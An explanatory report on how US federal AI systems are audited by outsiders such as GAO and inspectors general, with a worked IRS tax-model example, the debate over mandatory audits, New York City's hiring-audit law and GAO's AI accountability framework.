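# Third-party audits of AI systems in the US government

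## What a third-party audit of federal AI is and who carries it out

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, uses AI models to help choose which tax returns its staff examine. Staff can examine only a small share of returns, so a model's score can determine whether a household has to produce its receipts. An auditor of such a system checks whether the returns it flags contain more unpaid tax than those it does not flag, and whether anyone at the agency would notice if they stopped doing so.

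A third-party audit of federal AI is an examination of an AI system against stated criteria by someone independent of both the agency office that runs the system and the vendor that built it. Federal agencies use AI to detect fraud, screen travellers, support patient care and plan military operations. Several kinds of outsiders check these systems, and they have very different legal powers.

### What the auditor examines

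Definitions of an AI system vary, so an agency that lists its AI under one definition may omit systems that an auditor expects to find. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body: a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses a broader description. Its AI accountability framework for agencies, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), concentrates on machine learning but counts older expert systems, whose rules programmers wrote by hand, as a first wave of AI. A tax filter made of a hundred hand-written rules is AI under GAO's description but a debatable case under the OECD's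 definition.

The model is the part of the system that turns an input into an output. In machine learning, developers give a learning algorithm a large set of examples, called the training data, and the algorithm infers a rule that fits them, so nobody writes the model's rules directly. For a tax model, the examples might be past returns, each labeled with whether an examiner found an error. The system also includes the incoming data, the score above which a return goes to an examiner, and the examiner who reads the score, so it can work badly even if the model is decent.

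Agencies list their AI by use case, the specific purpose it serves. A language model that summarises letters from the public and drafts replies has two use cases, and an auditor might find it adequate for summaries but unfit for replies.

### Audit, assurance and the words around them

In an audit, the auditor compares what they find with criteria set beforehand (a law, a standard or the agency's own stated goal), then reports findings and usually recommendations. Evaluation is a looser term. AI developers use it for measuring how a model performs on a set of test tasks, which they can do with their own products; in government it also means a study of a programme's results. In an impact assessment, an agency sets out whom a system might affect and how. Kim and colleagues class these assessments as mainly internal tools, and an auditor can use one as evidence without accepting its conclusions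 unchecked. Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a particular standard, so its value depends on that standard.

Assurance is harder to define. Kim and colleagues borrow the term from accounting and contrast it with audit. They say an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and tends to be punitive. Assurance also examines the process that produced those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and aims at improvement. Federal practice doesn't fit this distinction well. GAO's auditors examine how an agency governs and monitors a system as well as what the system produces, and they recommend improvements, so much of what the paper calls assurance is called audit in the federal government. Government auditors also use "assurance" to mean the degree of confidence that their evidence supports.

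In a first-party review, the people who built or run an AI system check it themselves. In a second-party review, a customer checks its supplier, as when the IRS tests a model it is about to buy. A third-party reviewer belongs to neither side. Kim and colleagues require only that reviewers come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which would allow another office of the same agency to do the review. How independent a reviewer is depends a good deal on who pays them and who can stop the work.

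### Who audits, and by what authority

GAO is the auditor most independent of the agencies, because it belongs to the legislative branch and has no part in running the programmes it audits. Under the U.S. Code, its head, the Comptroller General, evaluates a federal programme on the office's own initiative, when either House of Congress orders it, or when a committee with jurisdiction requests it.

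Agencies must also give GAO the information it requires about their activities, under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*. If an agency does not provide a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can write to the agency's head, who has 20 days to describe what the agency is withholding and explain why. GAO can then report the refusal to the President and Congress, among others, and can sue 20 days after that report. GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence. The President or the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies' use of AI, can also block a suit over certain deliberative or law-enforcement records by certifying that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations.

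GAO can subpoena a private company only for records that a law or an agreement already gives it access to. Whether GAO can inspect a vendor's model may therefore depend on the terms of the agency's contract with the vendor.

GAO's independence from the executive branch is in dispute at the end of 2026. In November, President Donald Trump chose Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director, for the 15-year post of Comptroller General, the head of GAO (Heckman, 2026, *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*). Ueland would be in charge of auditing how agencies follow AI rules issued by OMB. Ueland responded to such concerns by saying, "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). By 1 December, a Senate committee had advanced the nomination and a floor vote was pending (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees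 up year-end confirmation*).

Each inspector general heads an audit and investigation office inside an agency. The Congressional Research Service counts 70 inspectors general in *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The President appoints those at cabinet departments and larger agencies with the Senate's consent, while the agency head usually appoints those at smaller bodies, such as commissions. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of Inspector General*, they are entitled to all agency material related to the programmes they oversee, whatever other laws provide, unless Congress has expressly limited an inspector general's access.

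Inspectors general were auditing AI before GAO published its framework. GAO notes that in June 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general recommended that the department adopt a standard definition of AI, a central repository of its AI projects and a security classification guide. These are basic steps, since an auditor can hardly test a department's algorithms before the department knows which ones it has.

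An inspector general is only partly a third party. The office is separate from the vendor and from the office that runs the AI system, which is enough for the definition used here. But it sits within the agency and reports to the agency's head as well as to Congress. The Inspector General Act, as published by HUD OIG (the inspector general's office at the federal housing department), puts an inspector general under the "general supervision" of the agency head but forbids the head to block an audit or stop one midway. The ban has exceptions. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on All Means All*, Brian told Congress on behalf of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that the Attorney General can prohibit the Justice Department's inspector general from doing an audit that would require certain sensitive information.

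The larger weakness is dismissal, because an inspector general who might lose the job over a report is less independent than the statute suggests. Since 2022, the law has required the President to give Congress more information before removing an inspector general. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, counted 17 removals of Senate-confirmed inspectors general in 2025 by November, with most of the posts left vacant for more than eight months, and called the removals flagrant violations of the legal procedure (CBPP 2025). A federal court also found that the administration had broken the law by skipping required steps, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. The offices continue to operate under acting heads, whom the 2022 law limits to certain officials from the inspector general community.

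Agencies can also hire assessors, such as consulting firms or university groups, whose authority comes entirely from the contract. They may well be independent of the vendor, but the office that pays them usually decides what they examine and who reads the results. The arrangement is sounder when an inspector general hires and supervises them, as happens with many audits of agencies' accounts.

Academics and journalists are independent of the agency and the vendor, but they have no more right to records than any other member of the public. They rely on freedom-of-information requests, data that someone agrees to share, or what they can observe of a system in use. These sources can be enough to find a problem. GAO's framework describes a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a model that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The researchers compared Black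 and White patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were at higher risk of bad outcomes. The developers had used health care spending as a stand-in for need, and Black patients tended to spend less at the same level of need. No statute requires an agency to respond to such a finding.

### How a government audit works

GAO and the inspectors general follow the Government Auditing Standards, known as the Yellow Book. It covers financial audits, attestation engagements (in which the auditor reports on a particular claim or subject) and performance audits, which assess whether a programme works and follows the rules. An audit of an AI system is usually a performance audit.

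GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) is the edition in force and applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. *Professional Standards Update No. 101* (Dalkin, Bingham and Gardner, 2026), a GAO bulletin for auditors, records no further update from April through June 2026. The new edition made few changes to how auditors gather evidence about a programme. Its main addition concerns the system audit offices use to manage the quality of their own work. Federal audit offices could delay building that system until 16 March 2026 because of the autumn 2025 government shutdown, according to an earlier bulletin, *Professional Standards Update No. 99* (Dalkin, Bingham and Gardner, 2026).

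The companion volume is the Green Book, which sets federal standards for internal control, the processes managers use to help a programme meet its objectives. Agency managers must follow the standards, and auditors assess agencies against them. The 2025 edition took effect with fiscal year 2026, according to GAO's *The Green Book*. Its additions include a process for identifying and responding to the risks of significant change, which could plausibly include replacing a clerk's checklist with a machine-learning model. GAO's AI framework dates from 2021 and cites the previous edition of each book, so auditors who use it have to look up the current text.

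A full finding under the Yellow Book has four elements: criteria, condition, cause and effect. As an invented example, suppose the IRS had set a goal that 60 percent of the returns its model flags should turn out to need a correction, and auditors want to learn whether the model meets it. The goal supplies the criteria, since auditors may hold a programme to its own stated aims. The auditors draw a random sample of 200 flagged returns and find the condition, which is that only 96, or 48 percent, needed a correction. The cause might be that the developers trained the model on returns from before a change in the tax law, and that nobody was responsible for retesting it. The effect, if the IRS examines 50,000 flagged returns a year, is about 6,000 more examinations that lead to no correction than the goal allows, because the model falls 12 percentage points short. To address the cause, the auditors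 would recommend that the IRS make a named office responsible for retesting the model every year and retrain it on current returns.

Auditors do not always need all four. If Congress only wants to know how far an agency has got in carrying out a law, auditors need to establish only the condition.

GAO's *Requirements*, the Yellow Book's text on evidence, requires the evidence for a finding to be both sufficient and appropriate. Evidence is sufficient when there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the finding is reasonable. In the tax example, the usual 95 percent margin of error for a sample of *n* returns with a correction rate of *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 200 returns at 48 percent, the margin is about 7 points, so the true rate probably lies between 41 and 55 percent, below the goal of 60 percent. If the auditors had sampled only 50 returns and found that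 24 needed correction, the rate would still be 48 percent, but the margin would be about 14 points. The range would then extend to 62 percent, and they could not safely report that the model misses its goal.

Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, and a large quantity does not make up for poor quality. The evidence must be relevant, reliable and valid, where valid means that a measure represents what it is supposed to represent. The health-care model failed on validity. Even millions of accurate spending records would not have given its developers a sound measure of who was sick.

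The Yellow Book sorts evidence into testimonial, documentary and physical. Testimonial evidence comes from interviews and questionnaires. For example, a programme manager might tell the auditors that examiners always review the model's score before acting on it. Documentary evidence already exists in some form, such as contracts, test reports or database extracts. Physical evidence comes from direct inspection or observation. For example, an auditor might sit beside an examiner to see whether the review happens. Evidence that auditors observe or compute themselves is generally more reliable than second-hand evidence, and evidence from an unbiased outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from management. An accuracy figure from the vendor's brochure is therefore weak support for a finding. Auditors who rely on an agency's figures have to find out what the agency did to ensure they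 were reliable.

### The steps of an AI audit

The steps below follow the usual logical order, but in practice auditors return to earlier ones. If they cannot get sound evidence on a question, they may redefine the objective so that the audit no longer depends on that evidence.

1. Set the objective and choose the criteria.
2. Find out which AI systems the agency has, and decide which use cases to examine.
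3. Obtain the records, the data and, where possible, access to the model.
4. Examine how the agency governs the system and where its data come from.
5. Test whether the system performs as the agency intends.
6. Test whether its errors or its burdens fall more heavily on some groups than on others.
7. Check how staff supervise the system in use, and whether anyone watches for a decline in accuracy.
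8. Write up the findings and get the agency's comments on a draft. When GAO makes a significant change because of those comments, the final report must disclose the change and the reason for it.
9. Publish what the law allows, then return later to see whether the agency has acted on the recommendations.

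## Why outside assessment is sought, and the case against requiring it

An agency's own staff could carry out most of these steps, and they usually know the system better than a visiting auditor does. People who want outsiders involved mostly accept this, but they worry that insiders have reasons to go easy on a system and may not think to ask the question that would expose its faults.

### The case for outsiders

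An official who championed a fraud-detection model has little to gain from finding that it doesn't work. The best-known examples of this conflict of interest come from companies. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked their critiques of large language models, which later proved central to the company's product plans.

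Hiring a consultant does not necessarily remove the conflict of interest. HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit from the consulting company ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documentation of only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. HireVue also controlled the release of the results and required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading them.

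People who work on a system together also tend to share assumptions about what could go wrong with it. Official testers can have such blind spots too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, tested commercial face recognition for years without comparing error rates across demographic groups. It began comparing them only after *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by outside researchers, reported accuracy gaps in commercial face-analysis software. NIST then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. NIST had always been independent of the vendors, but that independence alone had not led it to test for demographic differences.

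Outside assessment can matter for public trust even when the internal work is good. An agency cannot publish taxpayers' records, and a fraud model's exact thresholds would help fraudsters. An auditor can examine such material in confidence and publish a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the companies that build the most advanced models. It compares their auditors to financial auditors, who read private accounts so that investors don't have to take a company's word.

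Taxpayers who distrust the IRS's AI cannot switch to another agency the way a bank's customers can switch banks. Unlike private firms, agencies also generally have to explain their decisions and keep a record that a court can review. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) argues that AI strains this arrangement, because a model's "reasons" may exist only in internal computations that nobody can yet interpret. Although a court cannot judge whether such a model is sound, it could check whether competent people tested it.

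### What vendors disclose when governments ask

A cheaper option is to ask the vendor. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works for state and local governments by looking at the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors about their systems. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, created the form, and more than 300 public-sector organisations use it.

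Two researchers independently used a three-point scale to score how much 39 completed FactSheets disclosed, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors were fairly good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score for describing intended uses and limits. They disclosed much less about how they had built and tested the products. Twenty-two forms earned the lowest score on training data, and one vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned some measure. Other vendors gave a figure, such as 90 percent accuracy in internal testing, but did not describe the test data, so a city could not tell how often the system would be right about its own residents' questions.

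The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition posts completed forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treated them partly as advertising. They also feared that public-records laws would let competitors obtain technical details. Some vendors could not have answered fully because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it had been trained on. An outside auditor who questioned only the vendor could not get that information either.

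The scores measure disclosure, so a product with a nearly blank form might still work well. The forms were voluntary and mostly public, but a federal agency can make confidential disclosure a condition of a contract. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation with the vendor. They expect good oversight to also need independent audits, pilots or system testing, but did not test whether these would do better.

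### Lessons from other kinds of audit

Raji and colleagues looked at fields with a longer history of audits, including finance, environmental protection, food safety and health care. They conclude that results depend heavily on who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see and what happens afterwards.

The strongest evidence concerns who chooses and pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central pool than when the audited firms paid them. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Emissions-testing stations that also sold other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. After the energy company Enron collapsed, many people blamed its auditor's reluctance to lose a lucrative client. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting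 Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for the auditors of public companies and inspects their work.

Auditors can also be more lenient with organizations they have audited before, as an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found. Rotating auditors could help, but the evidence for it is mixed because a new auditor lacks the knowledge the previous one had built up. A new auditor might need months to understand an agency's data.

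The quality of an audit also depends on the auditor's competence. When food-safety inspectors observed the same conditions, they disagreed about how to apply the health code 60 percent of the time. Training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. Stricter standards can also help, although very detailed ones may encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement.

Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the biggest weakness of AI auditing. Every established audit system in their survey gave auditors some access to confidential information, while people who investigate AI from outside often have none and risk being sued. They also recommend that auditors investigate narrow questions, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of housing law, because a broad question like "Is there bias?" is hard to answer.

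They favour a register containing at least a summary of every audit result, so that companies cannot hide bad ones. The evidence on publication is less clear than the evidence on payment. Some restaurant-grading schemes produced inflated grades and drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

GAO does well on these tests because Congress funds it and the agency under audit does not choose its auditor. An agency office that hires a consultant to check its own model does much worse. Raji and colleagues warn that if the audited party selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and faces few consequences, a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a self-assessment. Their evidence comes from inspections of factories, cars and kitchens, and they acknowledge that it is selective. But if payment can corrupt a car inspection, it can probably corrupt an AI audit too.

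### The case against requiring audits

Opponents mainly object to making audits mandatory. In *Enhancing AI Accountability*, BSA, a trade association for software companies, accepts that some firms will want a voluntary audit to win customers, but argues that government should not require audits until international consensus standards exist. Financial auditors can check a company's books against settled accounting rules, and the PCAOB can discipline auditors who do poor work. AI has no comparable rules, so two competent auditors could examine the same system and reach different conclusions.

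BSA also says that few people are qualified to audit complex AI. A mandate could therefore leave companies waiting a long time for outside auditors when their own engineers already understand the product. Companies would have to give trade secrets and perhaps customers' personal data to outsiders, whose security might be worse. Large firms could absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

BSA would rely instead on internal impact assessments, which regulators could request during an investigation. It says companies already do similar assessments for privacy and can adapt them as the technology changes.

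Another objection is that audits slow adoption. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued that American businesses should be spending money on hiring more AI developers and engineers, and that audit rules would divert it to auditors and lawyers. Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they could adapt faster to new risks.

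Industry groups made similar points to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that collected public comments on AI accountability. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) summarises their comments. The HR Policy Association, which represents personnel executives at large employers, opposed requiring audits in employment at that time because there were no mature, accepted standards for measuring bias. TechNet, a technology trade group, called a mandate premature. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted industry to assess itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, replied that this was modest compared with the cost of developing the AI.

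Some of these objections are weaker for federal agencies. GAO can audit a programme without an international AI standard, because it can hold the programme to the law or to the agency's own goals, as in the tax example. The lack of standards matters more when an agency has set no goal, or when experts disagree about how to measure qualities such as fairness.

The shortage of skilled people fully affects GAO and the inspectors general, since they must compete with AI companies to hire them. Answering auditors' questions also takes time that engineers could spend improving the system.

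BSA's alternative also has a weakness, because a regulator who requests an internal assessment sees only what the company chose to write in it. Judging by the FactSheets, that could be very little, although companies would probably answer an investigator more carefully than they fill out a voluntary form.

### NTIA's report and what became of it

NTIA published its conclusions in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* in March 2024, under President Joe Biden. The agency favoured a mix of internal and independent evaluation, and said that independent evaluation might be necessary for the riskiest systems. It thought the costs were manageable, partly because auditors could put specific questions to a system without obtaining all the underlying data and could build on a company's internal assessments.

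NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) proposed that the government write guidelines for audits and auditors, pay for test datasets and computing power, and require independent evaluation of high-risk AI where needed. It also suggested national registers of high-risk AI uses, AI incidents and completed audits.

NTIA conceded that the government might not yet be able to require audits of every high-risk system, because the field was immature. But it drew the opposite conclusion to BSA's, arguing that requirements, perhaps with a delayed start, would make the field mature faster, since few people train as AI auditors or write audit standards while nobody has to buy an audit. In the meantime, it said, auditors should publish their methods so that others could check them.

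The politics soon changed. NTIA had described its report as a follow-on to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. NTIA had also wanted Congress to support the AI Safety Institute, a federal body for testing AI. Caputo notes that the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

NTIA's main ideas on audits were still proposals in 2026. That January, Brundage and colleagues called for a programme to accredit auditors of advanced AI, and reported that outside assessors generally worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. The nearest equivalent to NTIA's proposed register of high-risk uses is the OMB inventory, which covers only the government's own AI. Agencies reported 3,611 use cases in the 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact, according to Caputo.

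### New York City's audit law

New York City has required audits since July 2023, when Local Law 144, passed in 2021, took effect. The law covers private employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor examine the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The main calculation is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor result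 and keep using the tool.

#### How many employers complied

Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

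These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many, and publish nothing. Outsiders cannot tell whether that employer is exempt or evading the law, a situation researchers call "null compliance".

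#### What the audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8, a warning sign, in 53 percent of the published audits. But 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the results a great deal. Suppose that in the example above another 20 applicants, all women, had not stated their sex. If the tool rejected them all, counting them would lower the women's selection rate to 40 ÷ 120, or 33 percent, and their impact ratio to 0.67. If it advanced them all, the rate would rise to 60 ÷ 120, or 50 percent, and the ratio to 1.

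Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely because it assumes all the missing applicants belong to one group at a time. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same demographic make-up as the others, the share fell to 28 percent.

The city also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide discrimination. Suppose one employer's tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another's advances 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.6 for the less-favoured sex. Together they advance 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is a perfect 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's official example of the calculation appears to merge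 data this way, blurring the differences between jobs and even between employers.

Auditors may use test data when real data are too scarce. A few used this option poorly, including some who generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which reveals nothing about the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. They also leave open how the auditor gets access to the tool and interprets the evidence.

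#### How the city enforced the law

DLA Piper reports that the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

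The department relied on complaints to find violations, but the city often failed to pass them on. When state auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 information line, 75 percent never reached the department. The department also had not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. It agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

BSA's warning about immature standards partly applies here, since vague rules allowed weak audits. But clearer standards would not have stopped employers from exempting themselves or choosing their own auditors, or made the city check compliance. Local Law 144 is therefore evidence against a mandate that leaves so much to the audited party. It is much weaker evidence against outside assessment in general, and an outside auditor, the Comptroller, found what the city had missed.

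#### What it means for federal agencies

The city law is only a loose parallel to federal audits. Federal agencies do not choose whether GAO audits them, and GAO has rights to records that a private bias auditor lacks. The closest resemblance is that federal agencies make the first judgement about whether their own uses of AI are high-impact, so an agency could avoid extra safeguards by describing a score as advisory.

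The Comptroller's audits of New York City's own AI are a better comparison, because a government auditor examined a government. According to Smart Cities Dive, a follow-up found that the city's technology office had partially implemented all three recommendations from a 2023 audit. Outside scrutiny had probably helped, but the office still had not finished developing requirements for approving AI tools, procedures for data quality and for monitoring accuracy and bias, or a definition of acceptable use.

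### Who should audit federal AI

Caputo proposes three layers of review. Each agency would have its own audit unit, which would know the systems well but might miss the same problems as the developers. GAO and the inspectors general would check from outside, with more technical staff than they have now. A central office would review the systems that affect people most, much as a White House office now reviews major regulations. CAISI or a similar body could help decide which tests each kind of system needs.

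To give agencies a reason to cooperate, Caputo suggests that courts practise "deference to audit". Courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had documented and tested its AI and obtained independent confirmation that the system met set standards. A person who lost benefits could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed.

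A central office could spot a fault that several agencies share and act before a system goes into use, but it may be hard to keep independent. Caputo suggests that it might sit within OMB, whose 2025 memorandum on AI also directs agencies to accelerate their use of AI. OMB would then be both promoting AI and deciding whether particular systems were safe to use.

Congress might once have responded by creating an executive agency whose leaders the President could not freely remove. That became much harder in June 2026, when the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent allowing such protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*. GAO avoids part of this problem because it belongs to the legislative branch, but the dispute over its next head shows that a President can still influence it.

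Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors, under public supervision, assess the companies that develop the most advanced AI. The proposal could also affect agencies that buy those companies' models. A non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board would set standards, subject to government approval, and could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs. The plan's weak point is that audited companies commonly pay their auditors, and Brundage and colleagues say that alternatives to this arrangement need urgent study.

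Public and private auditors could divide the work. A private auditor could examine a general-purpose model once for all its customers, and GAO or an inspector general could examine how a particular agency uses it. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that the government buy AI for high-stakes fields such as health and defence only if an accredited auditor has examined it.

### Accrediting the auditors

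Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor is competent, and it matters most when the audited party picks the auditor. In Raji and colleagues' survey, every system that allowed this also required accreditation. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to a government licence, because licensing tends to reduce the supply of auditors and the evidence that it improves quality is mixed. They would open accreditation to academics, public-interest groups, law firms and journalists. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of accreditation, with specialist endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity, and extra training for academic researchers who already have many of the technical skills.

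Standards bodies have since addressed part of BSA's complaint. ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard for organisations that audit AI, was still a draft when BSA wrote its statement, and the final version came out in July 2025. It sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. However, this certification does not establish that a particular model is accurate.

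Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced the VET AI Act in 2024. It would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for the internal and external evaluation of AI, but would not have required audits. The bill did not pass before that Congress ended.

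## Choosing the criteria: the GAO framework, White House rules and technical standards

Even a competent, independent auditor needs criteria for judging an AI system. In the tax example, the IRS had supplied one by setting a goal that 60 percent of flagged returns should need a correction. Many official documents on AI offer only principles, such as fairness and transparency, which an auditor cannot test until someone decides what would count as violating them.

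Suppose the tax model flags 3 percent of returns from low-income households and 1 percent of other returns. One official calls this unfair because poorer households are three times as likely to face an examination, while another calls it fair because flagged returns need correction equally often in both groups. Both uses of the word are reasonable, so a criterion would specify which comparison matters and how big a gap is tolerable, for example that correction rates among flagged returns may not differ by more than five percentage points between income groups.

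Experts whom GAO consulted in 2020 agreed that principles can guide an auditor but are not enough to judge whether a system meets its objectives. Besides the law and the agency's own goals, they suggested using the agency's internal controls and established standards for related fields such as cybersecurity and privacy. They warned that those standards might not cover social and ethical problems in enough detail.

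It matters a good deal whether the agency has to follow the source an auditor cites. Managers who ignored a voluntary framework can reply that they never agreed to it, which is harder to say about a binding rule.

### How GAO built its framework

GAO wrote its AI accountability framework to turn principles into practices that an auditor could look for. Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, told FedScoop in *GAO issues AI accountability framework for agencies* that independent verification had been largely missing from the discussion of AI bias. GAO did not want to wait for the technology to mature, because the agency would then always be catching up.

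GAO worked on the framework from February 2020 to June 2021. On 9 and 10 September 2020, it held a forum of 23 experts from 20 organisations, including auditors, developers, lawyers and civil liberties advocates. Its staff also conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications, 58 found through a literature search and 10 suggested by experts. They listed the practices these sources recommended and kept only those that at least two independent sources called important. They also checked that each practice was relevant to the Yellow Book and the Green Book, then sent a draft to everyone who had attended the forum.

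The two-source rule is a fairly low bar. A practice could meet it because informed people considered it important, without evidence that agencies following it ended up with better systems. The draft's outside reviewers were the same people whose views had gone into it. The literature search stopped in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the framework's examples are mostly models that predict or classify.

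GAO also decided not to write separate guidance for each kind of AI. Ariga said covering individual uses would have taken decades, so the team focused on what all AI development has in common.

### The 31 practices

The framework groups its practices under four principles.

| Principle | Applies to | Key practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The organisation | Clear goals; roles and responsibilities; values; workforce; stakeholder involvement; risk management |
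| Governance | The system | Technical specifications; legal compliance; transparency |
| Data | Building the model | Sources; reliability; how the agency categorises data; choice of variables; use of synthetic or filled-in data |
| Data | Running the system | Dependencies between data streams; bias; security and privacy |
| Performance | Each component | Documentation; metrics; assessment; suitability of outputs |
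| Performance | The whole system | Documentation; metrics; assessment; bias; human supervision |
| Monitoring | Continuous checks | Monitoring plans; acceptable drift; records of results and corrections |
| Monitoring | Continued or wider use | Whether the system is still useful; conditions for expanding it |

Some practices appear twice under performance because a system can fail even when its parts work. For example, a model might score tax returns well while the software that sends its scores to examiners drops a tenth of them.

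For each practice, GAO lists questions to ask and procedures for answering them. In nearly every procedure, the auditor collects certain documents or data, reviews them, and then interviews the people involved. The auditor can then compare what staff say with the records. Some practices apply only to certain systems.

### One practice from question to judgement

One performance practice is to define precise, consistent and reproducible metrics for the whole system. GAO's questions about this practice include which metrics the agency uses, why it chose them, who is responsible for them and whether they fit the system's goals. The auditor collects performance plans and system specifications, checks the metrics against the goals, and interviews programme managers and developers.

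In the tax example, suppose the IRS team reports that its model is 95 percent accurate, meaning it classifies 95 percent of returns correctly. The performance plan contains no other metric. The auditors also learn that about 5 percent of all returns need a correction. A model that flagged nothing would therefore also be about 95 percent accurate, but it would be useless because it would miss every return that needs a correction. When the auditors ask why the team chose accuracy, the developers answer that their software reported it by default.

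The metric is precise, and anyone with the data could reproduce it, but it does not fit the goal of finding returns that need a correction. The auditors therefore conclude that the IRS has only partly followed the practice. They recommend that it also measure what share of flagged returns need a correction and what share of all faulty returns the model flags.

### What the framework leaves open

Those auditors would not find in the framework how high either share should be. GAO acknowledges that the framework does not set exact criteria or an acceptable level of performance, because these often depend on the use. It also provides no specific criteria for cybersecurity or privacy risks. INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, an article for government auditors, described the framework as establishing a "benchmark" for safety, fairness and effectiveness.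 That term is too strong, because a benchmark usually includes a level to reach.

Auditors can partly work around the gap. The framework's first practice is to set clear goals, and its procedures call for auditors to check that the goals are specific and measurable. If an agency has no measurable goal, auditors can report that as a finding. The procedures also call for them to determine whether the AI works better than conventional approaches, so they can compare it with the method it replaced. If examiners found errors in 55 percent of the returns they chose by hand, a model whose selections contain errors 48 percent of the time is hard to defend, whatever its official goal. Auditors will find it much harder to fault an agency that sets an easy goal and has no records of the old method's results.

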